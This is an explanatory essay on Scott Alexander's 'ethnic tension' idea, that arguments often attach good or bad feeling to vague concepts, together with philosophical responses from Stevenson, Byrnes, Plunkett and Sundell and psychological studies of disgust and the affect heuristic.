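# "Ethnic tension": Scott Alexander's account of arguments over whether a concept is good or bad

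## What the 2014 post argues

"Ethnic tension" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for an argument in which each side tries to attach good or bad feeling to a vague concept, such as "Israel", "religion" or "feminism". He chose the name because he found the pattern easiest to see in ethnic tension, but the argument need not involve ethnic groups. He introduced the term in *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments*, a November 2014 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, and claimed that much public debate consists of such arguments and settles no question of fact, morality or policy.

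Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. Slate Star Codex was a main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose and largely online network of people who study how human reasoning goes wrong and try to reason better. Alexander often wrote there about bad arguments. He wrote this post because something in the previous day's post still bothered him.

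### Why changing the subject works

That earlier post was about the motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker defends a bold claim by retreating to a modest one when challenged, then returns to the bold one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term and, in *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology* (2005), listed it among five rhetorical manoeuvres he found in postmodernist writing. The name refers to a medieval castle, where the bailey is the pleasant, lightly defended land where the lord wants to live and the motte is the dank stone tower where he sits out an attack.

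Alexander's leading example in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* is a religious argument. A believer describes God as a supernatural creator who parts seas and heals the sick. When an atheist objects, the believer replies that "God" is just another name for the beauty and order in the universe, which the atheist does not want to deny. Once the atheist leaves, the believer returns to describing God as a supernatural creator who parts seas.

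Alexander was puzzled that this should fool anyone, since the two claims plainly differ and support for the modest one doesn't support the bold one. He imagines a man on trial for murdering his wife, with three witnesses against him, who argues that he cannot have murdered the President because the President is still alive. The judge is persuaded and lets him go. No real court would accept this argument, but the same substitution seems to work well enough in arguments about God.

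A correction from Shackel makes the puzzle harder. Writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, he objects to calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. He argues that a fallacy is an invalid argument that somebody makes, while a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, or body of propositions, and different people can hold different parts of it. Some adherents can push the bold claim while others, perhaps sincerely, defend the modest one. The modest believers must then be giving the bold ones something other than evidence, which Alexander says is good feeling.

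### A question outside the textbook

Alexander begins with the kinds of argument described in philosophy textbooks. People settle questions of fact, such as whether the Earth is getting warmer, with evidence. They can debate questions of morality, such as whether it is wrong to download music without paying, if they share a moral framework or at least agree on some cases to compare. Questions of policy combine fact and morality. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on whether a rise would increase unemployment, and partly on whether protecting the poorest matters more than a strong economy. Anyone who could resolve all the factual and moral claims ought to be able to settle the policy question.

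Alexander then asks his readers whether they are pro-Israel or pro-Palestine. Most people can answer at once, even if only to say that they are neutral because the matter is complicated. Hardly anyone responds "Huh? What?", and Alexander thinks more people should, because the question isn't about any particular fact, moral claim or policy. If a person supports a two-state solution with the border along some exact line, how far would the line have to move before the proposal stopped being pro-Israeli and became pro-Palestinian?

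The question also covers far more than borders. Alexander lists four disputes that one might expect people to judge separately:

- whether Israel was justified in bombing Gaza in response to Hamas rocket fire, with civilian casualties nearly certain;
- whether it was justified in building a wall that guards against attacks and severely restricts Palestinian movement;
- whether Palestinians have a right to return to territory taken in 1948;
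- who should control the Temple Mount.

He suspects that people do not judge them separately, and that one overall attitude, which he calls a "General Factor Of Pro-Israeliness", predicts a person's answers to all four. He wonders whether it explains 50 or 75 percent of the variation between people, but he did not measure it. If he is roughly right, this partly explains why nobody protests when a speaker switches points halfway through. The speaker is still arguing for Israel, so listeners consider the new point on topic.

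### The game for two players

Alexander describes what the speaker is doing by borrowing from emotivism, the view in moral philosophy that calling something good expresses a feeling and does not state a fact. In his summary, a person who says that donating to charity is good is saying "Yay charity!" and waving a little flag. Expressing a feeling is different from reporting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives the example of someone who boos. She shows dislike without saying that she dislikes anything, so she has said nothing that could be true or false.

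The emotivists offered a theory of moral language in general, but Alexander needs only the claim that "I'm pro-Israel" often works as a cheer. A reader can accept that and still believe that moral statements are true or false like any others. The emotivists also did not think that expressing an attitude made a sentence meaningless, so the word "meaningless" in Alexander's title is his own addition.

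A closer precedent for Alexander's idea is the American emotivist Charles Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when their wishes cannot all be satisfied. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in attitude, and their quarrel ends when both want to go to the same place. Two people who quarrel over "Israel" have no such definite object to agree on.

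Alexander presents their argument as a game. The players first pick a vague concept. Player 1 then tries to give it as much good valence as she can. Valence is the good or bad feeling that a concept carries for a person, which Alexander calls "karma". A concept gains good valence when the audience associates it with good deeds, good people, or their own group, or sees it as an oppressed underdog. So Player 1 says that Israel is the freest and most democratic country in the Middle East, is a strong ally of America, and shares America's Judeo-Christian values.

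Player 2 tries to give the same concept a bad valence, using moves that mirror Player 1's. She connects it with atrocities, bad people, a group the audience hates, and the powerful side of an unequal fight. She also has to weaken Player 1's claims, so she replies that Israel may give some freedom to its most privileged citizens, but that millions of people in the Occupied Territories have no say. She adds that Israel has often killed innocent protesters and is a neocolonialist state that allied itself with others like it, such as South Africa.

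A listener could accept most of the facts in both speeches without contradicting himself, and he would still have no idea where the border should run. Yet the winner takes a real prize, which is an advantage in the other kinds of argument. If Player 1 wins, the audience leaves with a strongly positive general factor. Any policy that she then presents as pro-Israel, whether it concerns Gaza, the wall or the Temple Mount, sets off a burst of good feeling, and her listeners start looking for reasons to support it. If Player 2 wins, the same policies meet the opposite reception. Alexander relies here on a familiar point about motivated reasoning: people who want to believe something ask whether the evidence allows it, and people who don't want to ask whether the evidence compels it. (He compares the result to an experiment in which hypnotised subjects felt disgust at an ordinary word.)

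The believer retreats to talking about beauty, compassion, Gandhi and St. Francis because this builds up good feeling around "religion". A listener who feels warmly about religion, and who has any leaning towards belief in a creator, will then find a reason to believe in one. The defendant in the murder trial can't do this because the court has to decide a specific charge, whereas the debate about "religion" is only about whether the concept is good or bad.

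The trick works equally well for attackers. Someone can defend feminism by equating it with the belief that women are people, and then gain what Alexander calls a "home field advantage" for any policy called feminist. An opponent can post quotations from the ten worst feminists on Tumblr until the whole movement looks ridiculous and evil. Alexander had called this second tactic weak-manning, which means attacking a real opponent who is more foolish than most on that side. In the previous day's Slate Star Codex post, he had asked in exasperation who would think it a good idea to argue over whether to feel good or bad about a vague concept. He now answers that everybody does, all the time.

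### How feelings travel between concepts

Alexander next extends the game from one concept to a network, in which each concept is a node with its own valence. A positive link between two nodes pulls their valences together, a negative link pushes them apart, and each link has a weight. "Israel" and "Palestine" have a strong negative link. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a prominent critic of Israel, has a positive link to Palestine and a negative one to Israel. Both of his links are weak, because people have many other reasons for their feelings about the Middle East and about Chomsky. Alexander says he knows nothing about neural nets and isn't sure he is describing one, but he supposes that the feelings keep adjusting until they reach some kind of equilibrium.

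He gives no formula, but a small invented example shows how the settling could work. Rate feelings from −10 to +10. A woman rates Israel at +6 and Chomsky at +4, and then she learns that Chomsky opposes Israel. Under a negative link, two feelings are at ease only when they cancel out, so the tension between them is their sum, which starts at 10. Suppose that each feeling ends up below its starting value by a fixed share of whatever tension remains. The share is 0.2 for Israel, which she has many other reasons to like, and 0.8 for Chomsky, about whom she knows little. Writing T for the final tension:

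Israel = 6 − 0.2T

Chomsky = 4 − 0.8T

T = Israel + Chomsky = 10 − T

So T is 5, and Israel settles at +5 while Chomsky drops to 0. If her feeling about Chomsky were better anchored than her feeling about Israel, the shares would swap, leaving Israel at +2 and Chomsky at +3. A link a quarter as strong, with shares of 0.05 and 0.2, would leave Israel at +5.6 and Chomsky at +2.4. In all three versions her feeling about Israel has changed, though she has learned nothing about Israel's conduct except whatever Chomsky's opinion is worth as evidence.

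Alexander keeps adding nodes to the network. Cuba supports Palestine and is socialist, and Che Guevara is linked to both Cuba and socialism. It follows that people who like Che should be more likely to oppose Israel's bombing of Gaza. Alexander decides this is probably true, after starting to dismiss it as a crazy result that discredits the model. With enough nodes, he thinks, the network might settle into something like the left–right axis. He expects the general factors to form a hierarchy, an idea he takes from research on IQ. Attitudes to global warming would feed into a broader attitude to environmentalism, which would feed into a general factor of politics.

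If this is how opinions form, a speaker can change what people support by changing the links. Alexander notes that activists on the American left connect global warming with the suffering of poor countries and set it against capitalism and creationists. He writes a rival version to appeal to conservatives, in which brave American scientists discover the problem, entrepreneurs find cleaner energy, and China and Russia go on polluting. Neither version covers how large the cuts in emissions should be or whether a given cut would do more harm than good. In both, the question is whether to be for or against "global warming", and the winners pick some solution afterwards.

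### Moving a feeling by moving a definition

Alexander predicts from the network that people will fight over which concepts connect to which, even when the connection carries no information. Astronomers can agree on Pluto's diameter, orbit and moons and still disagree about whether it is a planet, though little is at stake. More seems to be at stake in whether capital punishment is murder, which Alexander explains by saying that one side wants to direct the bad feeling attached to "murder" at executions.

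Suppose both sides agree to define murder as killing another human being, so that executions count as murder. The opponent of capital punishment reasons that capital punishment is murder and murder is evil, so capital punishment is evil. This resembles arithmetic, where a = b and b = c give a = c, but Alexander answers that there is no "Transitive Property Of Concepts". Concepts behave more like sets, and the argument establishes only that executions belong to a set that also contains some evil acts. He compares it to arguing that I belong to the set of humans, the set of humans contains the Pope, and therefore I am the Pope.

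People hate murder because of what happens in the typical case. A killer breaks into a house and shoots someone who wanted to live. A family grieves, the neighbours are afraid, and nobody gains anything that could make up for it. An execution shares some of these features, since a person dies and a family may grieve, but it lacks others, and its defenders believe that it reduces crime. No definition can settle whether they are right, or whether that would be enough to justify it. Nor does it help the defenders to insist that "murder" means unlawful killing and so excludes execution, because redefining the word doesn't change what happens in an execution.

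Alexander had earlier named this pattern "the worst argument in the world". The arguer puts a thing into a category whose typical member provokes a strong feeling, then demands the same feeling for the thing, however untypical it is. In his standard example, someone opposes a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. Technically he was, because he knowingly broke a law against protest, but he had none of the greed or cruelty that makes people dislike criminals. Alexander allows that the argument has some honest uses. "Taxation is theft" can be a way of asking why a person accepts in one case what she condemns in the other. Once she has given her reasons, the conversation has to move on to them. The network adds to this older idea an explanation of why such a weak inference persuades people. The label creates a link between two things, and feeling passes along the link without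 anyone checking which features they share.

Philosophers had described much the same device long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Stevenson summarizes his 1938 account of "persuasive definition", which gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force. For example, someone who says that true "culture" means imaginative sensitivity, not grammar or literary allusions, is trying to redirect the listener's admiration. Stevenson thought such definitions were central to moral reform, for good or ill. Alexander sees mostly the ill, and compares a clever definition to a system of mirrors that reflects bad feeling from genuinely evil things onto whatever the speaker wants to condemn.

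### When a concept belongs to a group

Alexander writes that good or bad valence also attaches to people, and that it looks like high or low self-esteem when applied to oneself and high or low status when applied to a group. He recalls a study in which researchers pretended to grade questionnaires about romantic relationships but assigned the scores at random. Participants told they were bad at fidelity tended to call fidelity unimportant, and those told they were good at it called it a great virtue. Alexander also recalls that a group of feminists attacked and threatened him when he was younger over something he had written. The experience left him with bad feelings about "feminism" that are not tied to any specific feminist idea, and he has to watch for them whenever he wants to judge such an idea fairly.

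Once a concept becomes identified with a group, nobody can oppose it without also lowering the group's status, so the members will defend themselves. Worse, attacking the group becomes one of the quickest ways to attack the concept. A debater can ignore the policy and portray its supporters as ugly, unlovable and disgusting. The group need not be ethnic. Alexander writes of "proxy ethnicities", and his main example is American liberals and conservatives, who seem to him increasingly like hostile tribes rather than people with different policies.

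Alexander finds the same confusion of a cause with its supporters in the 2008 presidential election. Ashley Todd, a campaigner for John McCain, falsely claimed that a supporter of Barack Obama had attacked her and cut a "B" into her face. A Fox News executive wrote that the incident could become a watershed in the election, and that if it proved to be a hoax, McCain's candidacy was over. Alexander points out that about 1 percent of people are psychopaths, so a movement of a million people contains about 10,000 of them. Voters learn nothing about either candidate's tax policy from one violent or dishonest supporter. The executive's remark is better evidence of what a commentator expected of voters than of how voters behave. But the expectation makes sense only if people have a single feeling about each candidate, which anything connected with him can improve or worsen.

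### Precision

Alexander's remedy is precision. Rationalists already valued numerical precision. If a quantity is 42, an estimate of 40 to 50 is more useful than one of 1 to 100. Alexander proposes a second kind, "precision as separation", in which the speaker picks one narrow question and keeps it as far as possible from any overall attitude. "Once you're debating 'religion', you've already lost," he writes. Two people can usefully discuss whether the first chapter of Genesis is literally true, or whether Buddhist meditation helps to treat anxiety disorders, and the answer to one should have no bearing on the other. They should separate "God the creator exists" from "there is order and beauty in the universe" as strictly as a court separates the murder of a wife from the murder of a President.

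According to the previous day's post, people who find it even slightly hard to tell whether someone has changed the subject probably never fixed what they were arguing about. The cure is to "taboo" the disputed word, so that everyone has to say what they mean without it. In an argument about Israel, two people might ask how many attacks the wall prevents and how much hardship it causes the Palestinians who have to cross it. They may well still disagree, but if one brings up South Africa or the freedom of Israeli elections, both can see that the subject has changed.

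Alexander closes by quoting a commenter who thought this naive. The commenter wrote that groups and people get things done, and that anyone who retreats into narrow questions will lose to opponents who don't. Alexander partly agrees, but replies that people can form communities in which everyone gives up such tactics together. He says these communities do better for it, because their members can settle disputes of fact and are spared constant personal attacks. This gives a group a reason to adopt the rule, but it helps a lone debater facing a hostile crowd much less, and Alexander does not forbid such a person those tactics. He grants that understanding ethnic tension makes it easier to use, but counts it as a gain that people who understand it can at least choose when to use it.

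## The case that feelings about broad concepts have meaning and use

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and writes about how the brain produces motives, has tried to explain what a feeling about "Israel" is if it is not a belief, a moral principle or a policy. In *Valence & Normativity*, posted in December 2023 on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, he calls Alexander's post a classic and agrees that liking "Israel" is not a judgement about anything in particular. He thinks it is a rule for producing judgements, and that the two players in Alexander's game are arguing over whether to adopt that rule.

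### A rule for judging plans

In Byrnes's model, the brain gives a valence to every thought. Some thoughts are plans, such as "I'm going to get up". If that thought has positive valence, the person will probably get up, but if it has negative valence, another thought replaces it and she stays in bed. Similarly, she will tend to bring about an imagined future if the thought of it is pleasant and to prevent it if not. These are snap judgements, and she may change her mind, but each is about a definite plan or future.

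A concept is usually only a piece of a thought. Byrnes suggests a simple model in which the valence of a whole thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its pieces. Your feeling about the thought of a teddy bear on your bed combines your feelings about this bear, teddy bears in general, things on your bed and fuzzy things, with weights that depend on what you are paying attention to. So someone who likes the moon will tend to like the idea of visiting it.

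This makes a liking for "Israel" what Byrnes calls a normative heuristic, a learned rule of thumb that judges plans and outcomes by the concepts they involve. The more a plan involves Israel, or resembles things that do, the more likely the person is to want to carry it out, and she is likewise more inclined to bring about a possible future the more it involves Israel. A dislike of Israel has the opposite effect, making her less likely to want such plans and futures.

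The speeches in the game then look less random. Player 1 describes cases in which the rule agrees with the listener's other rules. A listener who already favours freedom and democracy hears that Israel is the freest country in its region, finds that liking Israel gives the answer she would have reached anyway, and relies on the rule more. Player 2 looks for cases in which the rule fails badly. When the listener thinks of soldiers killing innocent protesters, a rule that favours whatever involves Israel conflicts with everything else she cares about, so she relies on it less or adopts its opposite. Byrnes attributes the change to a learning process in which a thought takes on some of the valence of another thought it often leads to.

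Alexander doesn't think anyone could give up normative heuristics, because people constantly have to judge new plans and would have nothing else to judge them with. He says he feels some dislike of "communism" and some liking for "ice cream", and sees no need to try hard to change either.

Yet arguments over whether to be for or against capitalism or religion often annoy Alexander, and he still calls them meaningless. He and a friend tend to agree on specific questions of economic policy, but "capitalism" has a strongly negative feel for the friend and a positive one for him. An equal and opposite disagreement about which things count as capitalism mostly cancels out this difference.

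Byrnes thinks the trouble is worst with big, vague concepts. "Religion" covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed trinket he once bought in a Vatican gift shop, and it would be surprising if everything in that collection were good, or everything bad. Someone with a strong feeling about the whole collection will either misjudge some of its members or redefine the collection, saying that the bad ones are "not really religion". His remedy is to ask for specifics, such as whether "communism" means Stalin's, Deng's, or that of a small band of hunter-gatherers. This is close to Alexander's call for precision, except that Byrnes lets people keep the broad feeling while they ask.

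Byrnes's account defends having the feeling better than it defends arguing about it in this way. The players do have something to argue about, since a rule of thumb can work well or badly. But a fair test of a rule needs a fair sample of cases, and each player picks cases in order to win. A listener who has heard only about Israeli elections has learned very little about how well the rule would work for the Temple Mount. Even a well-tested rule would only show that a plan is "more likely" to be good, which doesn't help anyone choose between two borders that both involve Israel.

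The additive model also has a problem, which Byrnes raised himself. If a supporter of Israel rates "fighting" at −2 and "Hamas" at −8 (invented numbers), the average is −5, so she should dislike the thought "I will fight against Hamas". But she likes it, and the more she hates Hamas, the more she likes it. Byrnes answered that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept, and a motivating one. Readers objected that he was inventing concepts after the fact to save the model, and had given no reason to expect that a suitable one would always exist.

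In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage. He now separates the brain's guess at a thought's valence, which it learns from experience, from the valence the thought actually gets. Only the guess is roughly additive. The actual valence often follows the guess, but an innate drive can override the guess, and he thinks social drives do this when someone enjoys the thought of an enemy's defeat. He explains the absence of something bad differently, saying that a driver who plans to avoid traffic is probably picturing clear roads, which are pleasant in themselves. He says he isn't sure of all the details.

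The drawback of the revision is that the sum no longer determines how a person will feel about thoughts of resisting or defeating people, and political argument is full of such thoughts. "Involves Israel" has to mean something more like "helps Israel", and Byrnes concedes that his phrase hides a good deal of complexity. The broader claim can still hold, because a learned rule could take account of whether a plan helps or harms the thing it concerns, though that rule wouldn't be a simple sum.

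### Good things that go together

In the next post of the series, *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes argues that the feeling can be evidence about facts as well as a guide to choices. Good traits tend to occur together, and so do bad ones. Talented people are more likely than others to be conscientious, murderers tend to be dishonest, and a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tires. Someone who knows only that she likes a company therefore has some reason to expect its next product to work.

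Byrnes thinks the way people acquire feelings makes this likely. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts, and "purple-shirt-wearer" would become an insult. Murder would then predict wearing a purple shirt, so one trait seen as bad would predict another. The dislike would be informative because a real correlation produced it.

He extends the point to two nonsense words. You have no idea whether a fleep is a kind of floop, but if Byrnes tells you that he likes fleeps and dislikes floops, you have a little evidence that it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you first thought there was a 10 percent chance that a fleep is a floop. If the two are unrelated, there is a 25 percent chance that he likes fleeps and dislikes floops. If a fleep is a floop, that chance is only 10 percent. The odds that a fleep is a floop then fall from 1:9 to 0.4:9,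 a probability of about 4 percent. That is a real change, though looking the words up in a dictionary would make it irrelevant.

The same holds outside the nonsense example. If a person knows nothing else, a general liking for Israel may be a reasonable first guide to whether the wall does more good than harm. Once she knows how many attacks the wall prevents and how it affects the people who have to cross it, her liking for Israel adds little. It may already rest on some of those facts, and if it does, treating it as separate evidence would count them twice.

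The usefulness of a feeling also depends on where it came from. A dislike that grew out of experience with murderers in purple shirts carries information, but a player in the game tries to create a feeling whether or not the facts support it. Alexander jokes on Slate Star Codex that he could probably turn people against a cause by shouting its name alternately with "communism" several hundred times. A listener could learn nothing about the cause from a dislike created this way.

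Byrnes sees another difficulty in his own account. He thinks the brain uses valence, along with features like appearance and smell, to sort things into categories. This is useful because people need categories mainly to make decisions. But it also means two people can use the word "religion" for different collections of things, with one person grouping things partly because they seem good and the other partly because they seem bad. Each will find that experience confirms their feeling about religion, but some of that confirmation comes from how they sorted things and isn't new evidence about the world.

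### Borrowing other people's judgement

Feelings can also carry information from one person to another. In the comments on Alexander's Slate Star Codex post, a reader who signed as "social justice warlock" compared judging by valence to voting a party line, which is a way of deferring to people who share your values and know more than you do. The reader gave the example of abortion, which they would probably oppose on untrained moral intuition alone. But people with similar values overall who call themselves feminists mostly want abortion to be available, and a warm feeling about "feminism" lets the reader rely on those people's thinking.

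Another commenter did not believe that political tribes arrive at their opinions this way. The warlock answered that even if every member of a group were less intelligent and less informed than you, the group's position might still be better than yours, because it has survived more argument and more people have had a chance to correct it. A third commenter, Randy M, thought it a decent strategy for an ordinary voter to study a few issues in depth, find someone who agrees with them on those, and take that person's advice on the rest.

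The warlock worried about feedback loops, which can make a party's consensus much less reliable. Suppose 101 party members each study a question independently and each has a 60 percent chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If 100 of them instead copy the remaining one, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time, although the party will look just as united. The warlock suggested that members could argue for what they privately think while still voting with the party, or that the party could appoint specialists, encourage them to think independently, and have everyone else consult their conclusions. A commenter called Mugasofer had once deferred in this way, based on the label "liberal". He came to think politics has a free-rider problem, and later that his tribe had systematically biased his views.

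Deference explains some moves in the game better than Alexander's account does. Player 1's claim that Israel shares America's values has no bearing on where a border should run, but it does bear on whether an American should trust Israel's judgement about the border. Still, a person who wants to defer doesn't need a feeling about a vague concept, because she can ask the narrower, answerable question of what well-informed people with her values think about a particular bill. Relying on the feeling is easier than asking but less reliable, since a hostile stranger can change the feeling with ten foolish quotations from Tumblr without changing what any informed person believes.

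At the end of his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander quotes an objector who defends group loyalty for a different reason, that it is the way to get things done. Alexander replies that people can give up such tactics together, and compares the situation to the state of nature, where people must do whatever it takes to survive. They leave it by forming communities built on "mutual disarmament". He argues that these communities become stronger than their less scrupulous neighbours, partly because would-be enemies want to join them for a better life. He expects outsiders to benefit too, from the questions that communities of careful arguers settle.

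One commenter replied that you can debate another rationalist but not Genghis Khan. He added that people who don't reason carefully will claim the word "rational" anyway and define it to exclude their opponents. The second point is more awkward for Alexander, because it makes "rationality" another vague concept to fight over, within the community that was supposed to have given up such fights.

Even after disarmament, people sometimes need an overall attitude. A voter with one ballot has to be for or against a candidate who has positions on fifty questions. She can judge each position separately and build her attitude from those judgements, as Alexander would want, but few voters have the time. The rest probably can't avoid some version of the warlock's shortcut, and the most they can do is choose carefully whom to copy.

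### Disputes over words

Philosophers of language challenge the word "meaningless" more directly, beginning with Charles Stevenson, the emotivist who distinguished disagreement in attitude from disagreement in belief. In the first essay of his collection *Facts and Values* (1963), he describes a union that wants higher wages and a company that refuses. They may disagree about the cost of living and what the company can afford, but their opposed attitudes determine which facts matter. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. If the company agrees to pay, the argument normally ends, even if the two still disagree about the cost of living.

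This solves Alexander's puzzle about changing the subject. In a disagreement in attitude, any fact that might change the other side's attitude is relevant. A speaker who jumps from the wall to the Temple Mount has changed the factual question but is still trying to influence the same attitude.

Stevenson also denied that such a dispute is empty when facts cannot settle it. In a 1937 essay he imagines a sympathetic man and a cold one who disagree about public relief for the poor and would still disagree if they knew all its consequences. No rational method can settle their disagreement, but the sympathetic man can describe the suffering of the poor so movingly that the cold man comes to see life differently. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn this, since he thought people's characters grow only through such contact. Unlike the players in Alexander's game, both men know they are arguing about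 whether the poor should get relief payments.

Stevenson's work on persuasive definition is closer to the cases of "Israel" and "religion". In the 1938 essay that introduced the idea, he calls words like "culture" prizes, which each man tries to bestow on the qualities he prefers. Some nineteenth-century critics, for example, said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet". Stevenson thinks it would be foolish to dismiss this as a mere matter of definition, because the critics were using a narrow definition to deny Pope an honourable title and so persuade people to disregard him. A reader deciding whether to go along with them has to know both Pope's poems and her own mind.

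Stevenson noticed that a speaker can get the same result by keeping a word's definition and changing the feeling attached to it. Instead of redefining culture as imaginative sensitivity, the speaker can call culture "fool's gold" and sensitivity the true metal. Alexander's post describes the same tactic seventy-six years later. Stevenson's 1944 book, *Ethics and Language*, takes the idea further. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Stevenson, Charles L. (1908–1979)*, he held that every persuasive definition has a counterpart among ordinary ethical judgements. Someone who says that true courage is knowing when to run could have said, just as persuasively, that knowing when to run is admirable. If he is right, people who disagree over such a definition could always argue about what to admire instead.

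David Plunkett and Tim Sundell developed a related idea without relying on emotivism. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), they describe "metalinguistic negotiation", in which people use a word to dispute how that word ought to be used. Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and each statement may be true by the speaker's own standard of spiciness. They are negotiating the standard because cooks who agree to call a dish "spicy" tend to stop adding spice.

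In a harder case, one speaker calls waterboarding torture, following a United Nations definition that covers any act inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to punish or obtain information. The other says it is not torture, following a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Both could be right in their own sense of the word. Plunkett and Sundell insist that the two still disagree, because they are recommending conflicting definitions for use in moral and legal discussion of how to treat prisoners.

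They separate what a dispute is about from why people have it. Martha and George may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy, but their argument is about the merits of Subarus. Likewise, radio callers who argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an "athlete" were arguing about how to use the word, probably because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

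Alexander says that questions such as "Is this organization a cult?" and "Is capital punishment murder?" are entirely about whether a speaker may redirect bad feeling. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, this dismisses too much. If a law forbids "torture", deciding what to call torture partly decides what an interrogator may do, so the dispute over the word is also about policy and isn't meaningless.

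However, this doesn't justify the inference that Alexander attacked. An opponent of executions may propose that people call them "murder", but her reason for the proposal has to come from what executions do. If people accept it, she can't then use the word as a further reason to oppose executions.

The analysis also requires that the choice of how to use the word have practical consequences. The cooks have a pot to season, and the lawyers have a prohibition to apply. Byrnes and his friend have no such decision to make when they argue about "capitalism", since they already agree about economic policy and would vote for much the same measures whoever won the argument. The players in Alexander's game don't even disagree about what "Israel" refers to, and neither has proposed any action. They do disagree in attitude, so calling their argument "meaningless" is too strong if it implies that nothing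 divides them. The word is fair if it means that neither could say what the other would have to do, or stop doing, if the argument were over.

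## What studies show about feelings and specific judgements

Alexander's argument depends on the psychological claim that a listener who has come to feel warmly about "Israel" will look for reasons to support any policy that carries the name. Byrnes and the commenters who defend such feelings agree that they affect judgement, but think the effect is often useful. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure the size of this effect, and Alexander cites one of their experiments.

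### Does feeling change judgement?

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander writes that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his team hypnotised people to feel strong disgust at the word "often". He says these people then invented plausible-sounding arguments against any policy whose description contained the word.

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) studied moral judgements of bad conduct, such as shoplifting or stealing library books, rather than judgements of policies. They hypnotised 64 highly suggestible participants, telling them to feel a pang of disgust on reading either "take" or "often" and then to forget the instruction. Participants then read short stories and judged how morally wrong the conduct was. Each story had two versions with the same meaning. In one version a congressman "will take bribes" from the tobacco lobby, and in the other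 he "is often bribed" by it. Participants read three stories with their disgust word and three without, which let the researchers vary the disgust while keeping the described conduct the same.

Wheatley and Haidt analysed the 45 participants who had forgotten the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the wrongness of the conduct at an average of 73.9 when their word was present and 64.7 when it was absent. The effect varied widely between stories, from about 24 points for second cousins who had a sexual relationship to 2 points for the library thief and none for a man who ate his dead dog. In a second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, the averages were 73.4 and 69.6, a difference that was statistically significant on one of the researchers' two tests but not on the other.

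The second experiment also produced the behaviour that Alexander remembers. One new story described Dan, a student council representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Participants rated his conduct 2.7 for wrongness without the disgust word and 14.0 with it. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something." Others insisted that his conduct was wrong but gave no reason. But 14 is close to the low end of the scale, so most participants can't have condemned Dan strongly.

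After each story, participants also rated something related to it, such as indoor shopping malls after the shoplifting story or university tuition rates after Dan's. These ratings were the nearest thing to a policy question, and disgust made no significant difference to them. They don't quite test Alexander's version, because the disgust word was in the story and not in the question that followed. A result more favourable to him came from asking participants how much they would like to do various activities. They gave 4.7 out of 7 to activities whose descriptions contained their disgust word, against 5.4 for those containing the other word. Taking a neighbour's child to see Harry Potter, for example, appealed less to some participants because of the word "take". This is what we would expect if, as Byrnes suggests, the appeal of a plan depends partly on the concepts in it.

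Later research makes the effect on moral judgement look much smaller. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments that disgusted people with something irrelevant, such as a bad smell or a filthy desk, and then asked them for moral judgements. On average, disgust made the judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. For example, if people's ratings of an act typically varied by 20 points, the shift would be about 2 points. The average effect was 0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments finding no effect were less likely to be published. When Landy and Goodwin added estimates of the results missing from the published record, the average fell to −0.01. Most of the experimenters had checked that their participants felt disgusted, so a failure to arouse disgust doesn't explain the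 weak results.

One experiment in their review closely resembles the hypnosis study. The researchers trained people to feel disgust at the word "part" and put it in half of a set of stories about wrongdoing. The word made no difference to how wrong people thought the acts were.

Tastes and smells had seemed the most powerful sources of disgust, but a well-known result about taste has also failed to replicate. In the original experiment, with 57 participants, people who had drunk something bitter judged wrongdoing more harshly. Ghelfi and colleagues repeated it in many laboratories for *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020), giving people a bitter, neutral or sweet drink before they judged six stories. According to *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, some effects were in the opposite direction to the original, and the margin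 of error around every effect included zero.

These failures weaken Alexander's illustration more than his argument. A bitter drink has nothing to do with shoplifting, so people may be able to ignore it, but a feeling about Israel is much harder to set aside when the question is about Israel. A better test would use people's feelings about the thing they are judging.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran such a test with technologies. They proposed that people use an "affect heuristic", relying on their overall liking or dislike of something to answer specific questions about it, such as how risky it is. Useful technologies may be safe or dangerous, but society tends to ban those that are both dangerous and useless, so risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. Yet people mostly rate the technologies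 they call risky as less beneficial. Byrnes's point that good traits tend to occur together can't justify this pattern if Finucane and colleagues are right about how risk and benefit are actually related.

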